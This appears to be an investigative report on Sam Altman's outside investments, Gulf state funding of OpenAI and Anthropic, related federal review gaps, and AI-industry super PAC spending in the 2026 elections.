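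Taylor testified that the present board knows enough about Altman's ties to other companies. He called Altman "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about them, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. Helion's spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal with OpenAI and had left Helion's board in March "to allow the companies to explore future partnerships". Taylor was under oath and is well placed to know what Altman told the directors, but he also has a stake in the answer because he leads the board whose oversight is in question. OpenAI's refusal of the $500 million investment is better evidence for the defence than either statement, since it shows that the company could turn Altman down.

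### The Reddit deal

In May 2024, OpenAI agreed to pay Reddit to use its content. Reddit's shares rose about 10% on the news, which raised the value of Altman's stake by $69 million to $754 million. OpenAI disclosed in its announcement that Altman was a Reddit shareholder, and said that its chief operating officer had led the partnership and its independent directors had approved it.

Two years later, Altman gave a fuller account in court. Molo accused him of an "obvious conflict" in leading negotiations over the deal, which was worth $200 million. Altman replied that the deal came out of mediation under the threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. He said that other people were in the room and that the board was to approve any final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

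Both accounts can be true if the operating officer led the negotiations and Altman helped. But the disclosure, though accurate about his shares, did not mention his role, so readers of the announcement would not have guessed that he had taken part.

### What the Musk trial revealed

Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and sued the company and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed its charitable mission. He also accused Altman of self-dealing. On May 12, 2026, Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, with their values at the end of 2025. OpenAI had never published this list.

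Altman's outside investments were together worth more than $2 billion. Helion made up most of the total. His stake in the payments company Stripe was worth $633 million, and his stake in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing, was worth $258 million. He had already sold his Reddit shares. The size of a company's contract with OpenAI is a poor guide to how large a conflict of interest Altman has. The chip maker Cerebras had a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, but Altman's stake in the company was worth only $3.2 million.

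In other evidence, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, disclosed an OpenAI stake of nearly $30 billion, holdings in two start-ups that Altman had backed and a share of Altman's family fund. When Altman recuses himself from a decision, his colleagues have to make it, so recusal is a weaker safeguard if the most senior of them has investments tied to his. Nothing public shows that Brockman made decisions about Helion.

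At the trial, Altman also acknowledged that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through an investment by Y Combinator, the start-up programme he used to run. He had testified to the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. Tech Brew reported that Molo suggested Altman had misled the senators, and that Altman's lawyers accused Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". Altman later called the interest a "tiny, tiny sliver".

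Musk had a clear commercial motive. He owns xAI, a competitor that is now part of SpaceX, and he was asking for $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reports that his earlier offer to buy OpenAI for $97.4 billion also came up in court. OpenAI called the lawsuit part of "an ongoing pattern of harassment". Musk's motive is a good reason to distrust his lawyers' interpretation of the deals and their choice of which ones to discuss, but much less reason to doubt the figures, since Altman himself confirmed the largest holding.

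On May 18, the nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims, as WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. The jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury therefore did not decide whether Altman had engaged in self-dealing. Musk said he would appeal, but DW reported that the judge thought an appeal might be difficult because the timing of his suit was a question of fact.

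### Letters from Republican officials

While the trial was under way, officials took up the Journal's findings. On May 8, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about conflicts of interest. His letter (House Oversight Committee, 2026) relies largely on press reports. Eight of its nine footnotes cite the Journal's April article, a Reuters report from the trial or Altman's profile in Forbes, and the ninth cites the rule that gives the committee its authority.

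Comer asked for a briefing by May 22 from an OpenAI officer responsible for the audit committee. He also requested all documents about that committee and every version of the conflict-of-interest policy since 2015. Warren and Trahan had asked for the current policy 21 months earlier. Comer's letter was not a subpoena and did not require Altman to testify, although The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported that it did.

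Comer said he was concerned that charitable money might inflate the value of companies in which executives had invested. That concern fits OpenAI only loosely, because Altman testified that the company had raised about $175 billion from investors. A bad Helion deal would therefore mostly have cost those investors, although the nonprofit above the company would have shared in the loss.

State attorneys general separately appealed to the SEC. The first reports named six, from Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and by May 12 Reuters had counted ten, all Republicans. They wrote that Altman "has a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest" and asked the agency to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before the company went public. They argued that stock indexes would quickly include a company of OpenAI's size, so state pension funds and ordinary savers would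 automatically own its shares and bear the cost of any self-dealing.

The argument about pensions is reasonable, but it depends on a listing that has not happened. The phrase "history of self-dealing" goes further than the public evidence. The reports show that Altman proposed deals that would have benefited him, but not that OpenAI overpaid for anything because of him. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who have the most direct authority over OpenAI's nonprofit, were not among the ten.

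All these officials were Republicans, and they wrote within days of Altman's testimony in a case brought by Musk, a major Republican donor. Partisanship may well explain the timing and tone. But there is no public evidence that they coordinated with Musk, and the Journal's article was reason enough to write. Two Democrats had raised the same concern in 2024.

### What had changed by December 2026

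OpenAI published no reply by the committee's deadline, and the committee appears to have announced no subpoena, hearing or findings since. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that House Democrats wrote to Altman in October, asking him to protect whistleblowers and keep a pause on a model in place.

The SEC declined to comment on the attorneys general's letter and has announced no action. It had already been looking into whether OpenAI misled investors, and Fortune (2024) noted that regulators were studying Altman's internal messages. Its silence is hard to interpret because SEC staff can question OpenAI privately about the draft prospectus the company submitted in June, and they normally publish their comments only after the listing.

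A prospectus would probably have to describe the Helion power agreements under Item 404, the rule on related-party transactions. It might omit the $500 million proposal, because OpenAI turned it down and the rule covers only deals a company has made or is still considering.

The Journal reported in April that some shareholders had privately questioned whether Altman should lead OpenAI through a listing and had suggested Taylor as a successor. The board and the largest investors continued to support him publicly. In December he was still chief executive, and the conflict policy remained unpublished.

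The visible changes are hard to credit to the press, because OpenAI had rejected the Helion investment and Altman had left Helion's board before the April article appeared. Leaving the board did little to reduce his conflict of interest, since he kept his shares. The Journal may have had more effect on the Stoke Space talks, but people close to OpenAI said only that the talks were inactive, not when or why they had stopped.

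Altman has suggested that he should have taken OpenAI shares from the start. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that, in an interview published in October, he called his lack of equity a "big trust-destroying thing". The attorneys general had also complained that his interests had "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's performance. Shares would give him more reason to care about the company's results, but they would barely have changed his incentives over Helion. If he had owned 1% of OpenAI and the company had lost its entire $500 million, his share of the loss would have been $5 million, against a possible paper gain of $9.9 billion. Selling the Helion stake would remove that conflict, and barring him from proposing or promoting deals with Helion would at least limit it.

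## Gulf money at OpenAI and Anthropic

Foreign government investment that helps an AI company may harm national security. OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken money from Gulf monarchies, and both have argued that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI.

Most of the money comes from sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of a state. The most active in AI is MGX, set up in 2024 by Abu Dhabi, the richest of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Critics fear that such investors could gain influence over a technology with military uses, or let it reach China.

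Altman's dealings in the Gulf came out gradually over two years, through newspaper reports, a public announcement and a long magazine investigation. A single leaked message revealed both Anthropic's change of policy and its chief executive's reasons for it.

### Altman's search for money in the Emirates

In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the UAE government, about raising $5 trillion to $7 trillion for a venture to make AI chips. At the time, only the United States and China had an annual output above the lower figure. Many OpenAI employees first heard of the plan from the newspaper, according to a later New Yorker investigation quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Jan Leike, who co-led one of those teams, sent a message urging him not to give the false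 impression that anyone had approved the effort.

Nobody financed a venture on that scale, but Gulf investors did put money into OpenAI itself. Goldman (2024) reported in *Sam Altman's quest for cheap AI power* that by September 2024 the company was rumoured to be negotiating with MGX. In return, she wrote, the Emirates wanted easier access to advanced AI chips, which the UAE's president was in Washington that week to seek. The United States restricted sales of these chips to Gulf states because it feared that the technology would leak to China. MGX joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024.

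OpenAI itself announced the largest project, Stargate UAE, in May 2025. This data centre near Abu Dhabi is the first foreign branch of Stargate, OpenAI's planned network of American data centres, in which MGX was already an investor. The Emirates were also looking for other tenants because they planned a five-gigawatt cluster, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). In exchange, the UAE agreed to fund American AI infrastructure "at least as large and powerful", in the words of David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser.

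The Emirati company G42 is building and financing OpenAI's data centre site, which covers about 19 square kilometres of desert, according to The Next Web (2026). The Wire China reported that Sheikh Tahnoon founded G42 in 2018. He also chairs a fund that owns part of OpenAI.

American officials worried mainly because of G42's past. A report by the minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee repeats press accounts that intelligence officials caught the firm passing on American technology that improved China's missiles. G42 promised to sell its Chinese holdings, but the staff cite reporting that it moved them to a new investment firm instead. Democrats wrote the report to criticise Trump's policy, and outsiders can't check the missile claim because the intelligence behind it remains secret. G42 has denied having ties to the Chinese government or military.

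### The New Yorker investigation

On April 6, 2026, the New Yorker published a profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that ran to more than 16,000 words. They had worked on it for about a year and a half. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they said they had interviewed more than 100 people connected to Altman and spoken to him over a dozen times, including fact-checking calls.

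They also obtained two sets of internal documents. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, compiled about 70 pages of Slack messages to persuade fellow directors to remove Altman. Dario Amodei kept notes of his dealings with Altman before leaving to found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the two reporters' description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The reporters found no single decisive piece of evidence in either set.

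Notes made at the time are usually more reliable than memories years later, but both men now run competitors of OpenAI. Rivals also tried to influence the reporting. Farrow said that intermediaries of Elon Musk, some of them paid by Musk, circulated dossiers of allegations about Altman's private life. Farrow spent months checking the allegations and found no corroboration. The remaining findings are more credible because he rejected the most damaging rumours.

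OpenAI had published only a summary of WilmerHale's review of Altman's 2023 dismissal. Farrow and Marantz established that the law firm delivered its findings orally and never produced a written report. Future directors and shareholders therefore can't read the full findings. Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the briefing. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed.

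OpenAI disputed several points, including how Holden Karnofsky, then a director, voted on the company's move to a capped-profit structure. According to the notes that Farrow and Marantz cite, he voted against it. The board's lawyer warned that dissent might invite an investigation, and the minutes recorded an abstention. OpenAI replied that several employees remembered him abstaining, and it supplied the minutes. The minutes do little to settle the matter because their accuracy is in dispute.

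Altman conceded some of the criticism. He told the reporters that he tends to please people and avoid conflict, that this had caused problems earlier in his career, and that he was changing. Days after publication, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, though the timing alone does not show that the article prompted the attack. Altman then published a long response calling the article "incendiary", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*.

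### What the investigation added about foreign governments

In OpenAI's early years, when it was still a nonprofit, executives discussed getting rival powers, including China and Russia, to compete for its future technology. Staff called this the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at Anthropic, said Greg Brockman's goal was to create a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation had to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous. In a prisoner's dilemma, parties who each act in their own interest all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If one government paid, the others would feel they had to pay as well.

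Executives raised the approach with at least one potential donor. OpenAI told the reporters that it was one of many ideas considered for a time, and Brockman said he had not meant it seriously. But documents from the time and several participants indicate that executives grew more excited about it, and the company dropped it only after employees talked of quitting. Page Hedley, then a policy adviser at OpenAI, thought Altman gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers, though the documents can't confirm this view of his motives.

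Farrow treated the Gulf deals as the current version of this concern. He told WNYC Studios that people in the industry and the national security establishment see Altman's fundraising as "nakedly transactional" and fear it gives autocracies a kind of power the United States may later be unable to control. In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a podcast from the national security site Lawfare, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) also discussed Altman's "entanglements in the Gulf" as a security issue.

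In Altman's defence, Farrow also said that raising money in the Middle East has become standard in Silicon Valley. He said Altman still drew much more "grumbling" than others because he sought so much money and promised so much infrastructure in return. Marantz added that who pays for a film matters less than where a company puts a machine that might do the work of a whole country's experts. A shareholder in Abu Dhabi can't seize a model that runs in Texas, but if the model runs in Abu Dhabi, the local government controls the land and the power supply and could try to take the hardware.

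Marantz and Farrow have sometimes spoken more loosely than careful reporting would allow. Marantz said OpenAI was building a data centre in the UAE seven times the size of Central Park, using about as much electricity as Miami. Those figures probably describe the whole planned cluster, which other companies will share. Farrow told The Verge that Altman turned to building in Abu Dhabi in "the very first days" of Trump's presidency. But the project announced in January 2025 was the American Stargate, and the Abu Dhabi site followed in May.

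The interviews show that Altman's promises to Gulf rulers alarmed well-placed people, but they do not establish that any Gulf government has influenced OpenAI's models or obtained its secrets.

### Amodei's message to his staff

Anthropic had been more selective about foreign money. In 2024, it reportedly ruled out Saudi investment on national security grounds. That same year, an investment company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, still bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The sale became public through the bankruptcy court.

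In July 2025, WIRED published an internal Slack message in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably "enrich dictators". "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," he wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. The American Bazaar also quoted him as writing, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are." But he thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on.

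He argued that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without Middle Eastern capital, of which he estimated more than $100 billion was available, according to Particle News' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*. To limit the investors' leverage, the company would negotiate narrow, purely financial deals that gave them no influence over how it developed the technology.

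The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that Anthropic couldn't have raised enough money elsewhere. Its later rounds were so large that a Gulf contribution may well have mattered, but the public doesn't know how much of each round came from the Gulf. Amazon and Google were willing to invest tens of billions of dollars, which weakens the claim that Anthropic had no choice.

Second, a financial stake must give its owner little influence. A shareholder with no board seat and few votes can't direct research, but a private company that is spending heavily soon needs more money, so it has a reason to avoid offending a fund that might lead its next round. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 weakened this influence, because the company can now sell shares to the public and MGX can sell its shares to anyone.

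Others objected that Anthropic was being inconsistent. Amodei had written that democracies should "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world". In May 2026, Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. Biddle (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* that the paper did not mention that Abu Dhabi owns part of Anthropic. He called this a double standard and said the company was as "ethically flexible" as its competitors.

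Anthropic could answer that selling shares to an authoritarian government is less dangerous than giving it chips or models, the distinction behind Amodei's "purely financial" condition. That would answer the charge that the investment contradicts the paper, but it wouldn't explain why a paper about authoritarian power left out Abu Dhabi. Readers could reasonably expect to learn from such a paper that an authoritarian government was a shareholder. The omission does not show that MGX influenced the paper, and the paper's main argument was unlikely to please a shareholder that wanted fewer restrictions on chip exports.

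### What the Gulf funds put in

Gulf funds have since joined the largest funding rounds at both companies. The table shows the total size of each round, but the amount Gulf investors contributed is undisclosed.

| Date | Company | Size of round | Gulf investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | MGX |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | Qatar Investment Authority |
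| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | MGX, as a co-leader |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | MGX, as a co-leader |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | MGX and Qatar Investment Authority |
| November 2026, not yet closed | OpenAI | Up to $20 billion | A UAE group that includes MGX |

Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) describes MGX's role in the three rounds from February to May 2026. MGX also invested in Musk's xAI in January, so it has backed three direct competitors, and in July it closed a new $49 billion fund for AI companies. Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports Qatar's second investment in Anthropic.

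Anthropic's listing made these stakes very valuable. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes the fund as one of the chief beneficiaries, and *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) puts its gain at $20 billion, which implies that MGX owns at least about 1% of the company. Amodei predicted that Gulf investment would enrich authoritarian rulers, and it has done so on a large scale.

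Even a listed company can leave such an investor out of its ownership table if the stake is 5% or less. At the offering price of $83 a share, 5% of Anthropic was worth about $70 billion, so a foreign government could have held tens of billions of dollars of its shares without appearing in the table.

OpenAI has come to rely more on Emirati money. In October 2026, it was seeking $30 billion from investors including MGX and the American asset manager BlackRock, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). A month later, it had cut its target by at least a third and the valuation it sought from as much as $1.5 trillion to $1.25 trillion. The UAE group had promised several billion dollars and was expected to be the largest investor, while SoftBank and the investment firm Coatue were discussing a few hundred million each. These figures come from an unnamed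 report summarised in TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*, so they are less certain than a company announcement.

### What official review covers and keeps secret

The American government has two main ways to control these dealings, both largely private. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It can attach conditions to a deal, and the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell.

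CFIUS can review any deal that would give a foreign investor control of an American business. Since 2018, it has also been able to review smaller stakes in companies that have critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, but only if the investor gets a board seat or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in important decisions about the technology or data. Many filings are voluntary, but a fund owned by a foreign government must generally notify CFIUS before it acquires 25% or more of the votes in such a company.

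A stake that carries none of these rights can fall outside the committee's authority, whatever its price. The narrow, purely financial deal that Amodei described to his staff comes close to this. If Anthropic kept to his terms, Gulf funds gained less influence, and the government may have had less reason to examine them.

The law forbids CFIUS to publish what companies submit and exempts the material from freedom of information requests. The committee's annual report gives totals by country and industry without naming the deals. Congress can receive briefings but must also keep company information confidential. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the committee reviewed an investment, or what conditions it set, unless a company or a leaker discloses it.

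CFIUS does not review a data centre that an American company uses abroad. The government instead relies on export licences, which the Commerce Department must grant before the most advanced AI chips can be shipped to the UAE. The department consults the Defense, State and Energy departments and can require security measures or restrict who uses the chips. Applications are also confidential, although officials sometimes announce the result. In November 2025, the Commerce Department said it had authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

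The president can change this system quickly. On the day he arrived in Riyadh in May 2025, Trump rescinded a Biden-era framework of detailed limits on chip exports, according to Phenomenal World (2026). Older licence requirements still applied to the Gulf, but his administration could now grant licences as part of wider bargains with each government.

Reporters uncovered dealings around those bargains that would probably not appear in a licence file. The New York Times interviewed more than 75 people about two transactions. In the first, a firm controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon made a $2 billion deal involving World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the Trump family and the family of Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff. In the second, two weeks later, the White House agreed to give the UAE access to hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

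Common Dreams, summarising the investigation, described the $2 billion as a deposit into World Liberty. IEEE ComSoc gave a more precise account, in which the Emiratis used World Liberty's digital currency to invest in another crypto company. World Liberty still benefited, since it holds the dollars that back its currency and can earn interest on them. The sequence gives fair reason to suspect that one deal was made in exchange for the other but doesn't prove it, and the White House has denied any conflict of interest. OpenAI was not a party to the crypto deal, though its Abu Dhabi project depends on the chips.

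Farrow told The Verge that a stronger national security review of Middle Eastern infrastructure projects was one possible reform, though he said he was not recommending specific policies. Existing rules leave a gap. Chip licences cover the hardware and CFIUS covers investment in American companies, but nobody has to assess a company's Gulf commitments as a whole. Reviewers who considered those commitments together could assess whether a state that finances a company, hosts its computers and negotiates with the US government has gained more leverage than any single deal would give it. If the findings stayed secret, though, the public would still depend on leaks to learn whether the review had been serious.

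### Whether any deal changed after publication

No public evidence shows that either company cancelled or changed a Gulf deal because of a published report. Qatar invested in Anthropic within two months of WIRED's story, and MGX co-led a funding round within seven. OpenAI kept its Abu Dhabi project after the New Yorker investigation and was asking MGX for more money six months later. The cut in that round probably reflects investors' doubts about the price. If OpenAI had been worried about Emirati influence, it would hardly have let the UAE group become the largest investor.

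The countries plan is the only foreign funding scheme known to have collapsed under criticism, and OpenAI's own employees stopped it years before the press described it. Amodei also seems to have thought he had to persuade his staff, since he explained his reasons to them before the new money arrived. The investment went ahead despite WIRED's leak, but the leak put his "purely financial" condition on record, so outsiders can hold Anthropic to it if a Gulf fund ever gets a board seat or a say over the company's technology.

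War has been a more immediate threat to Stargate UAE than press exposure. After the United States and Israel began attacking Iran in February 2026, Iran struck energy sites, military bases and commercial data centres in the Gulf. By April, according to The Next Web, Iran had also conditionally threatened Stargate UAE.

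## Political spending, political ties and pressure on critics

Official filings are the main source on AI executives' election spending, but reporters and campaigners still have to find the entries, explain them and question the donors.

### What a super PAC must report

A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it gives nothing to candidates and doesn't coordinate its spending with them. It can take money from companies as well as individuals. Information about it reaches the public through the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in several steps:

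1. The committee registers and names its treasurer and bank, but no donors.
2. Once it has spent $10,000 for or against a candidate, it must report the spending within 48 hours. In the last 20 days before a vote, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. These reports show the candidate, the amount and the firm that received the money.
3. In its next regular report, it lists its donors above the $200 threshold, with their employers. Committees report quarterly or monthly in an election year, but can report only every six months in the year before.
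4. A report due 12 days before a general election covers gifts up to the 20th day before it. Later gifts appear a month after the vote.

Voters can learn within days which committee is attacking a candidate, but may wait months to learn who funds it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest super PAC, on September 12, 2025. The filing that named them came out twenty weeks later, on January 30, 2026.

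A political committee set up late in a campaign can avoid naming its donors until after the election. Leading the Future's network added Building the Future, a committee that supports candidates who favour data centres and that began running ads only in mid-October 2026. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile in a campaign finance tracker, reports that the new committee spent $2.5 million. The committee did not have to disclose any gift it received after October 14 until December 3, a month after polling day.

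The employer entries are also unreliable. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) reproduces the filings, which list Greg Brockman under OpenAI but give no employer for Anna Brockman. A search for donors from OpenAI would find only half of what the couple gave.

A super PAC's filings are better evidence of its funds than its publicity. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future announced more than $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025, and said it ended the year with $70 million in hand. The filings showed $49.6 million for the super PAC and its affiliates combined, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The higher figures may have included pledges or money held by a nonprofit.

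By the end of June 2026, Leading the Future had reported receiving $75.8 million. About 99% came from the two Brockmans and the two founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The table compares their gifts with the main ones from Anthropic and its chief executive, whose side wants stricter regulation.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date given | How it became public |
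| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andreessen and Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | August 22, 2025 | Filing released January 30, 2026 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | September 12, 2025 | Filing released January 30, 2026 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump | $25 million | September 2025 | Filing reported January 2, 2026 |
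| Andreessen and Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | February 11, 2026 | Filing for the period to March 31, 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million | May 4, 2026 | Filing of July 15, 2026 |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, a nonprofit | $40 million | February and July 2026 | Anthropic's own announcements |

### What nonprofits can keep private

Both networks include a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that may lobby and, within limits, spend on elections. If it gives money to a super PAC, the filing names the nonprofit but not its donors. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, found that one such group, whose donors are not publicly known, gave MAGA Inc. more than $21 million in 2025.

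The super PAC Leading the Future has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which advertises for federal AI rules that would override state laws. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found one traceable payment to the nonprofit, $500,000 from the super PAC by the end of 2025. That is far less than the cost of the multimillion-dollar ad campaign described in Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), so other money probably came from unnamed donors.

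OpenAI's connection to the nonprofit Build American AI is in dispute. On May 3, 2026, the nonprofit's executive director, Nathan Leamer, told a reporter that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. He later said the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future replied that OpenAI had never funded any part of its network and that the network's two leaders made all decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI or been involved with it.

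Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman, whose money could have reached the nonprofit through the super PAC. Leamer was well placed to know who paid him, but the super PAC's leaders dealt with the donors and he didn't. Build American AI could settle the question by naming its donors.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had advised on setting up the network, though OpenAI said he no longer had a role. Transformer also noticed that the network's positions changed along with OpenAI's. Build American AI endorsed an Illinois AI safety bill soon after OpenAI did. That could be a sign of OpenAI's influence, but the lobbying group might also have followed its best-known ally or accepted a bill that had already passed.

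In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million donation to Public First Action and said that the nonprofit could not use either donation to influence an election. But a restricted donation can still help an election campaign indirectly. If the nonprofit had set aside $10 million from other donors for public education, it could pay for that work with Anthropic's money and give the $10 million to a super PAC. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists more than $7 million in transfers from the nonprofit to its super PACs, but the filings don't identify the original donors.

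Public First Action, which campaigns for AI transparency, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). About $60 million therefore came from other donors, most of whom the public can't identify.

Amodei and five other Anthropic employees, including Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI, also gave the network's lead super PAC about $3.15 million under their own names in May and June. Public First (2026) reported receipts of $3.41 million for the whole quarter, so more than 90% came from Anthropic employees.

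Super PACs can also obscure where their money goes. In May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election finance rules, filed a complaint with the FEC against Leading the Future's two party affiliates, Think Big and American Mission. The group's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accuses them of paying through shell companies to hide the real suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported that more than 90% of their spending had gone to two Delaware corporations, which were registered on the same day and used mail centres as their addresses. The payments are on record, but the violation is still only alleged.

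### Brockman and the reaction at OpenAI

Brockman's largest political donation before 2025 was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. His household's $25 million gift to MAGA Inc. made up almost a quarter of what the committee raised between July 1 and December 22, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*. Brockman told WIRED that he gave to shape AI policy, not out of party loyalty, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*.

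The filing shows that the Brockmans gave a large sum to a committee backing a president whose decisions affect OpenAI's business. It doesn't show that they asked for or received anything in return. Trump had promoted OpenAI's Stargate data centres eight months before the gift, so the gift can't fully explain his support for the company. Donors may also give to keep support they already have, and the filing can't rule that out. A bribery case would need evidence of an exchange, such as a message offering money for a particular official act.

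Many OpenAI employees objected to Leading the Future. One employee told Transformer that staff pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May 2026 to clarify the company's links with the super PAC. On June 1, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) stated that the company had given nothing to any super PAC or candidate, that Brockman's support was personal, and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

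That month, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction. He wrote that he and his wife had given the super PAC $25 million and "have no plans to donate more at this time". The super PAC had said the couple would give $50 million. The New York Times made the message public at the end of September, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

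Staff pressure is the most likely reason for the retreat. Brockman's message was about the effect on colleagues, and it came soon after the meeting with Lehane. Lovely (2026), drawing on internal Slack messages, also credited the employees in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. The press helped by keeping the donations in the news, but Brockman had announced his decision internally more than three months before the Times story, so the story can't have caused it.

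Some OpenAI employees also spent their own money against Brockman. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven of them gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter safety rules. They gave less than Brockman, but because election filings made their donations public, they could dissent openly without revealing anything confidential.

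Customers protested too, though the effect on OpenAI's business is unclear. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT said 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* later claimed the campaign had inspired "millions" to delete ChatGPT. Both figures come from the organisers, and people who pledged to cancel may not have done so. OpenAI knows how many subscribers left, but it may not know how many left because of the boycott, since customers don't always give a reason.

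### What the election spending achieved

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $21.3 million of it on Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Public First spent more supporting him than Leading the Future spent opposing him. Bores lost his primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

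AI super PACs tailored their ads to each party's voters. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Viewers would have had little reason to guess from such messages that AI investors or companies were paying for them.

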